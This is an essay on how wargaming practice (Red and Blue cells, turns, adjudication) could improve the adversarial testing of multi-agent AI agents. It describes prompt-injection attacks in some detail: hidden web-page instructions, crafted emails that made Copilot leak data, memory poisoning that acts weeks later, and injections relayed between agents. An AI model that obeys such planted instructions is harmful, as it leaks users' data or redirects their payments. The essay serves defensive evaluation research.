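# What professional wargaming can teach the adversarial evaluation of multi-agent AI systems

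## What a wargame is and how AI agents are tested against attackers

A wargame is a structured exercise in which people make decisions against opposition and face the consequences. Two Prussian officers, von Reiswitz and his son, wrote the rules for the modern form, Kriegsspiel, in the 1820s, and most armed forces have since used some version of it for training or planning. Businesses, emergency services and humanitarian organisations play wargames too. More recently, AI developers and security researchers have taken up the related problem of testing whether an AI system that reads email, browses the web and spends money can withstand deliberate attempts to subvert it. They use some terms from wargaming but have adopted relatively little of its method.

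Practitioners have not agreed on a single definition of a wargame. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) offers a working definition, a scenario-based model of warfare in which the players' decisions and the course of events shape each other. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* covers any "conflict or competition" and requires players who make decisions, friction that gets in their way, and consequences to which they must respond. The UK handbook treats adversarial play as perhaps the key characteristic of a wargame, while the NATO handbook treats a live opponent as one source of friction among several, alongside scarce resources, incomplete information and scripted bad news. The UK emphasis is more useful for learning about attackers.

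Wargaming is also less settled as a profession than its two centuries of use might suggest, and most of what AI testers could borrow from it is craft knowledge. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that wargames were widely used across the Defense Department but that none of the five military services had set standard education or qualifications for the people who run them. In *War Gamers' Handbook*, the US Naval War College's guide for its own staff, Burns, DellaVolpe and colleagues repeat an older verdict that wargaming "is still more a craft than a discipline".

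A computer simulation, which runs a model of something forward in time, can look like a wargame. It can be used within one, for example to calculate how many ships sink, but it is not itself a wargame. NATO Allied Command Transformation holds that if an automated system makes the decisions, the result is computer analysis rather than a wargame, however many battles it runs. This is a problem for anyone testing AI, because an AI agent on the defending side is an automated system making decisions. It is sensible to count AI agents as players anyway, but much of the handbooks' advice deals with people who get bored, fear looking foolish or defer to a superior, and it may not apply to software.

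In a field exercise, real people operate real equipment. NATO adds that an exercise usually grades participants on how well they follow their training and procedures, whereas a wargame invites them to try something else. The boundary isn't strict, since the UK Ministry of Defence counts the US Navy's manoeuvres at sea between the world wars as live wargames. A seminar discussion may have a scenario and a room full of experts, but nothing anyone says changes the situation. The Ministry borrows a test from the political scientist Rex Brynen, who excludes discussions with no "causal interactivity, adversarial play, or temporal consequences". NATO is more lenient and counts the seminar as the loosest kind of wargame. By Brynen's test, a panel discussion of how criminals might attack a hospital's computers starts to become a wargame when someone plays the criminals and the panel has to deal with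 the consequences of their actions.

### Two turns of an invented game

Suppose a navy wants to know whether a port can keep unloading supplies during a blockade. The players sit in cells, which are teams with their own roles, goals and information. The Blue cell defends: it runs the port and must land forty shiploads in six weeks. The Red cell plays the adversary, with a few small boats, a stock of mines and the goal of stopping the supplies. A control cell, often called White, runs the game, passes information to the players and enforces the limits on what they may do. One of its members is the adjudicator, the referee who decides what each action achieves. (The colours vary. In the British handbook white stands for diplomats and aid organisations, and NATO's authors would rather drop colours and give each team a descriptive name.)

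Each turn stands for one week and consists of one cycle of planning, action, adjudication and feedback. In the first turn, Blue sends ships through both channels into the port and puts its minesweepers in the southern one. Red, in another room, mines the northern one. The adjudicator compares the two sets of orders, consults a table of odds, rolls a die and rules that a freighter has struck a mine. Control tells Blue where the ship sank, but tells Red only that traffic in the north has stopped.

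In the second turn, Blue diverts all ships to the southern channel. Red sees them queuing, holds back its remaining mines, and spreads a false report that it has mined that channel too. Blue has just lost a freighter and won't risk another, so it closes the port for five days to sweep a channel that has no mines. Red gets most of what it wanted without attacking a ship that week.

The second turn shows why it is useful to play the game out. Red's best move was possible only because of how Blue had reacted to the previous one, so a list of attacks drawn up in advance would probably not have included it. Blue's caution also counted against it, because a port that turns every ship away is safe from mines but loses the game. Real games vary widely in how they are run. A turn may take the players a few minutes or several days and may represent anything from seconds to years, and the adjudicator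 may apply fixed rules, personal judgement or a mixture. People have long disputed how far such a story supports conclusions about the world, and both handbooks warn against treating a game as a prediction.

### How testers attack an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools and takes a series of actions toward a goal. A chatbot can answer a question about flights to Lisbon, while an agent can also open the airlines' pages, compare prices, fill in the form and pay. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) adds that an agent keeps track of its situation from one step to the next and can act by sending messages to other agents. A multi-agent system consists of several AI agents, often working with humans, that share tasks, messages or infrastructure. In an accounts department, for example, one agent might read invoices, another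 match them to orders and a third make the payments, while a clerk approves the large ones.

The best-known attack on such systems is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The model receives both its user's request and the contents of a web page as text, and it can't reliably tell instructions it should follow from text it should only read. An agent may therefore obey white text on a white background that tells it to forward the user's passwords, though no human would see it. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta et al., 2025) calls this the indirect form. In the direct form, the attacker is the user and types the instruction. The paper cites EchoLeak, a mid-2025 flaw that let attackers use crafted emails to make Microsoft Copilot send out sensitive data without any action by the user.

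Persistent memory and messages between agents give injected instructions more ways to affect newer systems. Persistent memory consists of notes that an agent saves in one session and reads in later ones, so an attack can take effect long after it is planted. Chu describes a document, found in a routine web search, that corrupts an agent's memory and changes its behaviour weeks later in an unrelated session. One published attack, MINJA, used only ordinary queries and got false memories stored 98.2% of the time, although the agent must later act on a false memory for the attack to succeed. Hidden instructions can also travel in the messages agents send one another. Chhabra and colleagues report an experiment by Lupinacci and colleagues in which 94.4% of the agents were vulnerable to prompt injection and all of them were vulnerable to attacks that exploited their trust in other agents.

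AI red teaming means testing an AI system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. Some testers improvise attacks by hand. To compare systems numerically, testers usually build a benchmark, a standard set of test cases that anyone can rerun. For agents, they generally write a set of ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill or summarising an inbox, and a set of attacks, which they plant in the emails, web pages or files the agent must read to do the tasks. They then run the agent on every combination of task and attack and record whether the attacker's goal was achieved. If success leaves a trace, such as a transfer to the wrong account, a short program can check for it. If success depends on wording or intent, the testers often give the transcript to an AI judge, a language model that scores another system's conduct.

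The main result is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal. If 14 of 200 planted instructions work, the rate is 7%. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, two benchmarks from 2024, both measure prompt injection against agents that use tools. Such tests are cheaper than wargames, and a developer can repeat them after every change to the system, whereas the UK Ministry of Defence states that wargames are not reproducible.

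### What the usual tests leave out

Chu collected 116 papers on agent security published between January 2021 and April 2026 and found three recurring faults in how researchers run evaluations.

Most evaluations use a fixed list of attacks, chosen before the test begins, that doesn't change in response to the defence. A real opponent watches what fails and tries something else, as Red did in the port. An attacker who does this is called adaptive, and usually succeeds much more often than a fixed one. Chhabra and colleagues report that adaptive attacks had a 50% success rate against eight defences built specifically to stop indirect prompt injection.

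Evaluations also tend to report how many attacks a defence stopped but not how much legitimate work it stopped by mistake. Chu gives the example of a defence that blocks 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 40% of honest actions. No business could use it, yet it would look excellent in a table that showed only attack success rates. Blue also stopped legitimate work when it closed the port, but the game revealed the mistake in its count of ships unloaded.

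Researchers also test agents one at a time, even when the threat involves several. An agent that resists every instruction on a hostile web page may still obey one of those instructions when another agent passes it on. Testing one agent alone cannot reveal this weakness or show how far a compromise spreads.

Chu compared ten benchmarks in the survey and found that all of them stop within a single session. None covers an attack that enters memory in one session and takes effect in another, or one that lies dormant in the model until a trigger appears. If that is right, nobody can use these benchmarks to show whether a defence against slow attacks works. Chu proposes that researchers report results against both fixed and adaptive attackers, publish false alarm rates, mix models from different families when they test several agents together, and leave at least five session changes between planting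 an attack and activating it.

The counts may be unreliable, because Chu sorted the papers without a second reader to check and gives the number of defence papers as 18 in one place and 15 in another. The search left out most conference talks by hackers, company advisories and red-team reports, so it covers published research better than what developers do in private. One of the ten, Colosseum, does not have the single-agent fault, because it looks for collusion among cooperating agents. Still, the three faults follow from the design of a test that runs a prepared list of attacks against one agent and counts the successes, so they do not depend on the exact numbers.

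### Two meanings of red teaming

AI testers and wargamers both talk about red teams, but the shared term doesn't mean that AI testers already have what wargamers have. In British military usage, the Red cell plays the enemy inside a game, while a red team independently applies critical thinking to someone's plans and assumptions and may never play anyone. The UK Ministry of Defence finds the confusion common enough to advise wargamers to use the word "team" only for red teams.

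*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces how "red teaming" came to mean different things in the military and in computer security. The colours come from Kriegsspiel, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for its enemy. The RAND Corporation kept them in its Cold War simulations, with red as the Soviet Union. After the intelligence failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq, the US Army set up a school at Fort Leavenworth that taught officers to challenge assumptions and resist groupthink. In computer security, the National Security Agency had used red teams since the 1980s to imitate attackers and look for weaknesses in classified systems. The AI field took the term from computer security and mostly uses it to mean a search for flaws in an existing model. The paper argues that this misses the point of the older practice, which began by asking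 whether the plan was sound at all. The argument is about purpose and does not rest on measured results, but others describe the practice in much the same way.

CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, drew on a workshop with people from universities, government and industry. The participants generally agreed that AI red teaming uses adversarial methods, and acknowledged that it has no established best practices. Testers typically learn what the model must not do, then try different prompts until one makes the model do it. Most exercises examine the model apart from the software and people around it. CSET also notes that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none, so its results are a snapshot under particular conditions and don't assure safety.

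AI red teaming has a Red of sorts, and human testers who try prompt after prompt even adapt within a conversation. But these tests mostly lack a Blue that notices the attack and responds, a control cell that decides who knows what, and a sequence of turns in which early success or failure shapes what comes later. A multi-agent system with human supervisors has all three in some form in daily use, since supervisors notice things, information reaches some agents and not others, and a compromise persists from one day to the next.

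Which of wargaming's methods would improve the testing of multi-agent AI systems against attackers who persist and adapt, and which would import wargaming's own weaknesses? The quality of the evidence varies widely. Practitioners' handbooks record what experienced designers recommend, but that doesn't show that it works. Historians can compare past games with the wars that followed, but organisations kept many of the results secret. Controlled experiments, with people or language models as players, can isolate one feature of a game, but only by simplifying the rest. In contests and exercises, determined attackers target AI agents under rules set by the organisers. Real incidents have no such rules, but investigators see only the ones that come to light. Statistical theory also limits what any of this evidence can show, because a finite number of failed attacks provides only limited evidence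 about whether the next one will fail.

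## How wargames set up the adversary and divide time into turns

Practitioners write wargaming handbooks from experience and seldom from tests. NATO Allied Command Transformation tells beginners that the best reference is experience and encourages them to watch existing games. Burns and colleagues set down five years of practice in one department and repeat a complaint that wargamers lack criteria for telling whether a game is flawed. Agreement between handbooks is also weaker evidence than it seems, because their writers borrow from one another. The Australian Army (2022) acknowledges that it compiled its *Wargaming Handbook* from the British handbook and two older works. The French forces' joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2024), took the definition of a wargame in its own *Wargaming Handbook* from NATO.

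Perla and Markowitz (2009) were somewhat more systematic in *Wargaming Strategic Linkage*. They interviewed wargamers at nine American organisations about games that span several levels of command, and found wide agreement on what makes such games hard to run, though these are still the opinions of one profession. None of these writers was advising people who test AI agents, so the case for applying a wargaming practice to AI evaluation rests on reasoning about how agents work.

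### Who plays Red

Marine Corps University's *5-33 Red Cell*, a short training lesson, puts the Red cell under the intelligence staff and has it play a "thinking" enemy that draws on the opponent's doctrine and reacts to the friendly side (Blue). CIMSEC's *Seven Reflections of a Red Commander* is a first-person account by someone who led the enemy side with experts from military and civilian intelligence agencies. These players had to know the intelligence record, turn it into a campaign, and understand Blue, sometimes as well as Blue understood itself. The UK Ministry of Defence allows for further hostile cells, such as organised criminals or armed groups, each of which may contain several factions.

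Even expert players can portray an enemy unconvincingly. *Wargaming and red-teaming* (Zwarts, 2025), a RAND Europe slide deck, lists common faults. Players act out a historical stereotype, experiment to see what happens, or choose whatever looks most logical or most aggressive. Organisers also determine much of the play through the briefing they write. Zwarts suggests having several Red teams compete, asking each for a range of options instead of one plan, and comparing their approaches.

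A company testing an accounts department run by AI agents might therefore put a fraud investigator in the Red cell with the prompt injection specialist, and give both time to learn how the department pays its bills. The warning about briefings also applies to AI attackers, because they take their role from written instructions.

Designers must also decide how closely Red should copy the real opponent. In the Marine Corps lesson, Red follows known doctrine, which keeps players from inventing a convenient enemy. The Royal Navy's Western Approaches Tactical Unit, which gamed submarine attacks on convoys between 1942 and 1945, instead started by asking how a U-boat might best approach a convoy at night. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the games suggested, correctly, that the submarines were slipping in among the merchant ships and using them as cover. Designers can copy an opponent's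 doctrine only if they know it. The Australian Army recalls how hard it was to "think red" about the guerrillas in Vietnam, who did not share the wargamers' military traditions, equipment or supply needs.

Attackers of AI agents probably resemble the guerrillas more than a regular army, because their methods are new and change quickly. Testers could run one Red that repeats documented intrusions and another that may try anything the system permits. If the second gets in and the first doesn't, the system withstands the known methods but has a weakness that testers would not have found from the record of past attacks.

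### What Red wants, and how freely it may pursue it

NATO Allied Command Transformation wants each team to have its own goals, such as destroying 40% of the opponent's air defences or keeping a leader alive until turn five. It wants facilitators to explain these goals first. After the game, analysts ask each team whether it reached its goals and why.

Goals like these force Red to make choices. If Red must get £200,000 out of the accounts department within a month without losing its access, it has to decide whether to take £5,000 today and risk discovery. In a typical benchmark each attack has one fixed target, so the results can't show whether an attacker would pass up a small success to get a larger one later.

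Red's freedom varies as much as its goals. At one extreme, Red is a script of hostile events that Control prepares and releases on schedule, whatever Blue does. The usual agent benchmark works this way. With a script, organisers can cover every topic they care about and give each Blue team the same test, but Red can't exploit a mistake nobody foresaw.

Burns and colleagues describe other games in which the control cell plays parts of Red "with no intent to try to win", mainly so that the players learn. The British handbook also lets controllers raise or lower the level of threat. Such an adversary would be useful for teaching human supervisors what a compromised agent looks like, but it would be a poor test of whether they can stop a determined attacker, because Red may have eased off when they were struggling.

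A free Red tries to win. The American naval officer William McCarty Little wrote in 1912 that the power of wargames lay in "a live, vigorous enemy in the next room", waiting to exploit any error. Testers need this kind of opponent to get evidence about adaptive attackers. But a free Red may spend the entire game on one weakness and leave the sponsor's other questions unanswered, and two free games are hard to compare because they soon diverge.

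Control therefore sometimes restrains Red. Under NATO Allied Command Transformation's handbook, the game director may constrain the opposing force, or direct it completely, so that the game meets its objectives. When the aim is to learn about the adversary, the director may constrain Blue instead. The handbook warns against fielding a weak adversary to make the friendly side look good, and says analysts should watch for this. It also notes that NATO's members generally agree on the threat picture, so their players find the enemy very predictable. The American exercise Millennium Challenge 2002 became notorious because of an argument over restraints on Red.

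Interference by the control team also damages play. Perla and Markowitz report that players who suspect the team of manipulating the outcome may fight it instead of playing the game. They favor leaving command decisions to the players, and the UK Ministry of Defence likewise warns against letting adjudicators become a dominant player.

AI testers have to put some limits on Red so that it doesn't rob real customers. But they can announce the limits before play and log every later intervention, so that readers of the results know what the test covered. If control forbids Red to telephone the clerk who approves large payments, Blue's success is evidence only about attackers who don't use the telephone.

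### What each cell may know

In an open game, all players have access to all information, while in a closed game each side receives only what it would realistically know. Wargame Developments (2019), a society of recreational wargamers, describes a simple closed design called the back-to-back game. Each side places its forces on its own copy of the same terrain model, out of the other's sight. The umpire decides which enemy forces each side can see.

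The Royal Navy's convoy games did much the same with screens. Players commanding the escorts saw the action through a restricted opening, and the organisers hid the submarines' tracks from them. Control may also keep some facts from everyone. Burns and colleagues cite the weather and other countries' reactions to the players' moves as examples.

Perla and Markowitz propose giving players any information they would certainly have in real life, with realistic delays and errors. For example, if two ships pass within 500 yards of each other in clear weather, both crews know immediately, but a headquarters finds out later and may receive an inaccurate report.

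Information limits matter a great deal when the attacker is a program that learns from its failures. An automated Red that receives the agent's full transcript after every attempt finds out immediately which filter stopped it, while a criminal outside the company would have to guess from an unanswered email. A corrupt employee might know as much as the program does. Both kinds of opponent are reasonable, but the tests measure different things, so testers should write down what Red sees and when. They should do the same for Blue, because supervisors who know which day an attack will come will be unusually alert that day.

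### One turn from start to finish

At the start of a turn, control gives each cell the current situation, a problem and a task. The players discuss it while a facilitator keeps them on schedule. The facilitator is supposed to keep any opinions about the right move private. The cell then commits to its decisions by writing them, with its reasons, on a form called a move sheet. In the design that Burns and colleagues describe, the control cell receives these sheets along with surveys and the note-takers' records. Adjudicators compare all the cells' orders, decide what happens and update the situation. Control tells each cell the consequences it is entitled to know about, and the next turn begins.

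NATO Allied Command Transformation adds that the form should ask only for what the game's purpose requires, and that limiting the number of actions makes players set priorities. If adjudication is slow, it suggests, the referees can work overnight and report in the morning. It also says that the game needs enough turns for players to experience the results of earlier choices, that each turn must leave them time to think, and that a practice round, "turn zero", lets everyone get used to the procedure on an easier problem.

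Agent testers could easily copy the move sheet, and it could show what an attacker was trying to do. An agent's log may not show this, even if it records every action the attacker provoked. If Red writes down its intention before it learns the outcome, analysts can tell a plan that worked from a lucky accident. They can also see which plans Red considered and dropped. Analysts should be cautious when Red is an AI model, because the reason it writes down may not be what produced its choice.

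### Alternating and simultaneous moves

In an alternating game, one side moves and then the other replies. This is easy to run but lets each side act without interruption during its turn. The Marine Corps Association's *Maneuver Warfare in Commercial Board Wargames* notes that in most board wargames a player can move every unit before the opponent can react with one. Designers sometimes use the order of moves deliberately. The UK Ministry of Defence suggests changing it occasionally so that one side can "steal a march" on the other.

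With simultaneous moves, each side writes its orders without seeing the other's, as the two cells did in the port. The adjudicator then has to work out where the plans collide. Perla and Markowitz describe a game in which each side submitted orders for a long period, such as four weeks. If the adjudicators found that the plans would run undisturbed until a decisive clash in week three, they moved the game forward three weeks and handed it back to the players. The method was sensible but slow. As time ran out, control told the adjudicators to play through the decisive points themselves, and the players objected that someone else was making their decisions.

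Testing a fixed defence against a fixed attack amounts to an alternating game in which each side moves once. Real attackers and defenders act at the same time, and either may be acting on information that the other has just made out of date. For example, a supervisor might restore an agent's access while Red is planting a second instruction. A game with simultaneous turns can reproduce this, but if the players alternate, the supervisor may see the instruction before restoring access.

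### Turn length and the clock

A game can also run on a continuous clock instead of in separate turns. Burns and colleagues give the example of thirty minutes of play for each day in the game. Players can act whenever they like, which makes the contest more competitive. But cells tend to produce orders at different rates, and the adjudicators may have to stop the clock to catch up. Perla and Markowitz regard the two methods as essentially the same, since a turn is one very long tick of the clock. They recommend turns for games with several levels of command.

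The main difficulty in dividing a wargame into turns is that people at different levels decide at different speeds. A pilot may have seconds, while a government may need weeks of briefings. If a game has three rounds of high-level decisions, each covering 30 days, and the players need an hour to play each day in enough detail, the game takes 90 hours. Adding staff doesn't help and may make matters worse. If everyone shares one clock, some players are frantic while others have nothing to do.

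AI agents make the mismatch much larger. If an agent acts every ten seconds and a human security team needs eight hours to complete its response to an attack, the agent takes 2,880 actions before the team finishes.

Suppose Red's agent acts every ten seconds and Blue's human security team takes eight hours to respond. If the testers choose eight-hour turns, the agent takes 2,880 actions before the team's one response takes effect, so the quality of that response cannot change the losses in that turn. If the testers instead let the two sides alternate single actions and resolve each one immediately, the team completes a response every ten seconds, 2,880 times faster than it could in reality, and Blue looks far safer than it is.

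Turns of ten minutes would be more informative because the test could then distinguish a quick team from a slow one. The eight hours would contain 48 turns, each with 60 of the agent's actions. On most turns the humans would write on their move sheet that they are still investigating, but they could do something useful before they finish. For example, they might notice an odd payment after half an hour and cut off the agent's access to the bank after two hours. The agent would have taken 720 actions by then, and the cut-off would affect the remaining 2,160.

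A turn should therefore be no longer than the shortest time in which any participant could change the result, and each action should take effect only after a realistic delay. Perla and Markowitz describe software that handles this timing. In their example, tactical play advances in five-minute steps and higher-level play in one-hour steps. An air strike that needs 50 minutes to reach its target takes ten of the short steps, and the software applies its effects at the right point in the longer ones.

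They also describe stop-action games, in which control freezes one level of play while another catches up. In a military game, this can leave expensive senior people sitting idle. Pausing an AI agent wastes very little, so testers could freeze the agents and their surroundings while the humans talk, as long as they count the discussion as elapsed time. After twenty minutes of discussion, the agent would get 120 actions. Testers can't hurry the humans, so a realistic test that includes people will remain slow.

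### Time jumps and unexpected events

Control can skip quiet periods to cover months in a few days of play, but this is risky. A US Air Force general named Link told Perla and Markowitz about a large computer-driven game he took part in. At the end of one day, the air players told the controllers to keep bombing the enemy in certain places. Overnight, the controllers advanced the game by several weeks and let the enemy switch to a different line of advance on the capital that Link's side was defending. When Link asked, the controllers said his aircraft had spent those weeks bombing the empty positions, as ordered.

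The players rejected the result because no commander would have kept bombing empty ground for weeks, and nobody had asked them whether they would. Before a jump in time, control could ask each side for standing orders and a list of developments that should interrupt it.

Testers will need such jumps in time for slow attacks, like an instruction planted in an agent's memory. They have to run ordinary work through the agent during each jump, rather than only change the computer's date, because new notes might bury or overwrite the planted instruction. They also need to stop whenever the human supervisors would have noticed something, or they will repeat the general's experience.

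Control can also introduce problems itself, and the UK Ministry of Defence mentions bad weather, mechanical breakdown, political interference and media attention. CICDE describes lists of scripted or random events that may help or hurt the players. Some games put these events on cards. If control shuffles the cards before play and draws them in order, it has less opportunity to rescue a losing side.

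For an accounts department, the cards might include a supplier who really has changed banks, a supervisor who goes on holiday, or a software update that makes an honest agent behave oddly. A defence that blocks the genuine supplier along with the impostor should lose points.

### Games that follow from one another

Designers often spread a problem over several games. In one of two orders that Perla and Markowitz distinguish, senior players go first and set the strategy and rules that their subordinates must follow in a later game. The Air Force Research Laboratory used a related design in which players first planned for possible crises years ahead. Many of the same people, in the same roles, then had to manage a crisis.

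In the other order, detailed small games come first and supply results that the referees of a larger game can look up. CNA, the research organisation where Perla and Markowitz worked, tried an informal version of this in a game about an imagined humanitarian emergency, played by about a dozen senior officials. Before play, the designers worked out the consequences of several broad options for the opening move. The officials' decision was close enough to one of these that the designers could adjust it slightly and jump forward several months. This worked, but Perla and Markowitz warn that prepared results limit what players can do, and that referees must improvise when someone thinks of a new option.

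The UK Ministry of Defence favours cheap, frequent games in small groups, because ideas from one game can develop in the next. Repeating a game with different assumptions also shows whether a finding depends on them. The head of FMC, an American maker of armoured vehicles, disliked what a wargame had implied about his preferred merger and kept telling his team to think again. The team replayed it several times from different starting assumptions and got the same answer, which he eventually accepted.

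These links mostly carry forward plans, rules and lessons. The handbooks give less guidance on carrying damage from one game to the next, although a long campaign against AI agents would depend on carrying forward both. Testers have an advantage over wargamers here because they can save the whole state of the system at the end of a game, including altered memories, stolen passwords, money spent and Red's own notes, and start the next game from that point.

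They can also separate the effect of the damage from that of Red's knowledge. If they restore the system but let Red keep its notes, any rise in successful attacks over a fresh start reflects what Red has learned. If they leave the damage in place and bring in a new Red, any rise reflects the foothold that the first Red gained. A benchmark that resets everything after each attempt can't measure either effect. Wargamers would struggle to run the same comparison with a single group of people, because the players would remember the earlier games.

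## How wargames decide outcomes and analyse the game afterwards

The ships and mines in a wargame exist only on paper, so an adjudicator has to decide what happens when they meet. In a test of AI agents, the software determines many outcomes, such as whether a payment leaves an account. Testers still need adjudication for anything they only simulate, such as a bank's fraud desk or a clerk's reaction to a telephone call. They also need it to interpret agents' actions, for example to decide whether an agent that forwarded a confidential file was obeying an attacker or doing its job.

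### Rules and judgement

Burns and colleagues sort adjudication into three types by how much discretion the referee has. Under rigid adjudication, rules and data chosen in advance determine the result, as in chess. Under free adjudication, the referee decides from experience, like a judge at an art show. Semi-rigid adjudication starts from the rules, but the lead adjudicator may change or overrule the result.

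Rigid rules can still include luck. Turnitsa (2016), in *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, describes a naval gun that fires 100 rounds, each with a one in four chance of hitting. A deterministic rule always awards 25 hits, while a stochastic rule lets the number of hits vary at random. OpAnalytics' *Adjudication*, a set of notes for a 2020 Australian Defence Force course, uses one random number to choose among several kinds of damage. In its example, a shot has a 12% chance of destroying its target, a 9% chance of immobilising it and a 14% chance of disabling its weapons, and otherwise leaves it in action. If the computer draws 0.183, the target is immobilised, because the number lies between 0.12 and 0.21.

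The split between rules and judgement goes back to Kriegsspiel. As wargaming became a routine part of their education, Prussian officers tried to write rigid rules for calculating the result of every engagement, and the rule books grew increasingly complex. Other countries took up wargaming after Prussia's victories of 1866 and 1870. Hanley (2017) writes in *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm* that semi-rigid and free adjudication became more popular as wargaming spread.

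Rigid adjudication limits the referee's bias and, if the rules are good, works quickly. Many hobby games don't need a referee. But players may try something the rules don't cover, and the numbers in the rules may be wrong. Turnitsa describes one popular set of rules for computerised games, the equations that Frederick Lanchester devised to study air combat in the First World War, and warns that their factors are extremely hard to get right. In the best-known version, each side loses fighters at a rate proportional to the number of its opponents and to how effective each of them is. A side's fighting strength is therefore the effectiveness of each of its fighters multiplied by the square of their number.

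Suppose 1,000 soldiers with an effectiveness of 1 fight 700 soldiers with an effectiveness of 2. The strengths are 1,000,000 and 980,000, so if they fight to the finish, the larger force wins with about 141 survivors. If the smaller force's effectiveness is 2.1 instead, its strength is 1,029,000 and it wins with about 118 survivors. A 5% change in one estimated rating reverses the result. OpAnalytics notes that such ratings move some of the judgement from the adjudicator to the game's designer.

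This matters for agent tests because testers often replace people with simple rules. If they program a simulated clerk to catch 80% of forged invoices, the result partly reflects their guess about clerks. They could rerun the test at 60% and 95% to see whether the conclusion changes. Wargamers at the US Naval War College make a related point in War on the Rocks about calls to computerise their games. They see many benefits in more technology but don't accept that it necessarily makes the analysis more rigorous.

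Free adjudication can handle any action, including ones the designers didn't foresee. The referee can also explain what a result means, which a table of losses can't do. Burns and colleagues report that their department often uses it because games about whole campaigns depend more on expert judgement than games about single engagements. They consider it less complex than rigid adjudication, whereas Turnitsa finds it slow and laborious for the referees. Both may be right, since a free game needs fewer rules written beforehand but more decisions during play. The main weakness of free adjudication is that results depend on the referees' opinions and biases. An AI judge that reads a transcript and decides whether an agent meant to deceive someone is also a free adjudicator, even if its instructions are long.

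Semi-rigid adjudication is probably the best starting point for agent tests. A program might count every payment to an unfamiliar account as a success for Red, and a referee could then correct the count when a genuine supplier has changed banks. In wargames this method adds work, because staff have to feed data into the rules and then discuss the output. In an agent test, feeding in the data takes almost no work. The testers should log every correction with its reason, because a referee who can overrule the program can also save a favoured side from losing.

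Burns and colleagues also distinguish closed from open adjudication, a separate question from whether the players have full information. In closed adjudication the referees decide among themselves, while in open adjudication both sides work out the result in a guided discussion. An open session can reveal why each side expected its plan to work, but Turnitsa points out that it takes up everyone's time, not just the referees'. It would also show Red how Blue's defences work. Testers who want to know how an attacker learns from limited information should therefore keep adjudication closed until the game is over.

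Adjudicators may also overlook some of what they should decide. OpAnalytics mentions resupply, the recovery of casualties and the arrival of replacements, which matter little in a short battle but a great deal over several days. The equivalents for an accounts department include changing stolen passwords, restoring a corrupted memory and checking old payments. If a test assumes that Blue can do all this instantly, Red's early successes will have hardly any lasting effect.

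### Matrix games and numerical estimates

Matrix games, invented by the American game designer Chris Engle, have few rules about what players can do. Tom Mouat, a British Army officer who has run such games since 1988, explains his version in *Practical Advice on Matrix Games* (Mouat, 2020). On each turn a player states something that happens, its measurable effect, and why it should succeed. The other players may give reasons why it should fail. If nobody has a good objection, the action normally succeeds. Otherwise the group needs a way to decide whether it does.

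In recreational games, the facilitator usually rolls two six-sided dice, and the action succeeds on a total of seven or more. Each strong reason in favour adds one to the total and each strong reason against takes one away. With no strong reasons on either side, the chance of success is 21 in 36, or 58%. Mouat accepts this slight bias toward success because it keeps the story moving.

Suppose Red argues that a clerk approves a false payment of £9,000 over the telephone, because Red can quote a genuine invoice number and it is the busiest day of the month. Blue replies that clerks must call suppliers back on a number already on file. With two reasons for and one against, Red needs a six or more on two dice, a 72% chance. If Blue had forgotten the callback rule, the chance would be 83%. The reasons also help explain the result, since if Red fails, it is probably because the clerk called the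 supplier.

The method needs few resources and lets players try attacks that no programmer has prepared, but it also rewards people who argue well. Mouat warns about players who list trivial reasons or repeat an accepted one in different words, and the facilitator has to decide which reasons count. Technical subjects are even harder to judge. At a 2022 meeting summarised in *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022), Jeremy Sepinsky of CNA praised matrix games but acknowledged their limits in working out the effects of cyber operations. Testers should run an attack on the real software when they can, rather than debate it. Matrix arguments are more useful for questions about the people and institutions around the software.

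For professional games, Mouat now prefers estimative probability. After the arguments, each player or team privately chooses a card that shows their estimate of the action's chance of success. The Game Crafter's *MaGCK Deck 1*, made for this purpose, has cards for 0, 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 and 100%. The facilitator combines the choices and rolls percentage dice. Mouat allows the mean but favours the mode, the most common choice, because it is faster to find.

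Numbers are useful here partly because people use words such as "likely" so differently. Mouat (2025), in *Dice, Risk & Adjudication*, notes that English has no adjective that most people take to mean a 30% chance. The larger reason is that groups often estimate better than individuals, according to research on crowds that Mouat cites. This happens only when the members have different information and form their opinions independently, and when there is a way to combine those opinions. Too much discussion at the start can make the group's estimates worse.

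Mouat concedes that players may find it hard to be objective about their own plans, so testers might ask referees instead. Suppose five referees, without seeing each other's answers, put the chance that Red's telephone call succeeds at 20, 30, 40, 60 and 90%. No value appears twice, so there is no mode. The median is 40%, but the mean is 48% because the 90% estimate pulls it up. If control rolls a number from 1 to 100 and gets 45, the call fails under the median and succeeds under the mean. Control must therefore choose the method before play so that it can't pick the outcome after seeing the roll.

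Control should also record the spread, here 70 percentage points, because five referees who all said 40% would have produced the same median. The referee who said 90% may have watched clerks approve payments without checking, while the one who said 20% may have assumed that clerks follow the rules. This disagreement points to a question the company could settle by watching its clerks for a week. *Expressing Uncertainty* (Jones, 2025) similarly suggests that how players, adjudicators and analysts express uncertainty could help in judging a game's insights and choosing what to research next.

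A panel of five AI judges would need the same independence. Five copies of one model with the same instructions would probably make many of the same errors, so close agreement would be weak evidence that they were right. In 2026, researchers tested some of these methods on AI judges.

When a ruling is in serious dispute, wargamers sometimes replay the game with the other outcome. OpAnalytics lists the obstacles: the software may not allow it, the players can't forget what they have seen, the analysts may mix up the two versions, and there is seldom time. A player who got into trouble by being aggressive may also become more cautious. With AI agents, testers can avoid most of these problems if they saved the system's state just before the ruling. They can then continue one copy with the payment approved and another with it refused. If Blue ends up in much the same position in both, the referees'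 disagreement doesn't matter.

### The adjudicator as a player

Downes-Martin (2013) argued in *Adjudication* that referees in some wargames are the dominant players rather than impartial controllers. The problem arises in games about unfamiliar situations. When two tank companies meet, referees can use physics and the record of earlier battles to work out roughly what could happen, and then only have to choose among the possibilities. They have no comparable evidence for an information war during a regional nuclear conflict, because few if any have taken place.

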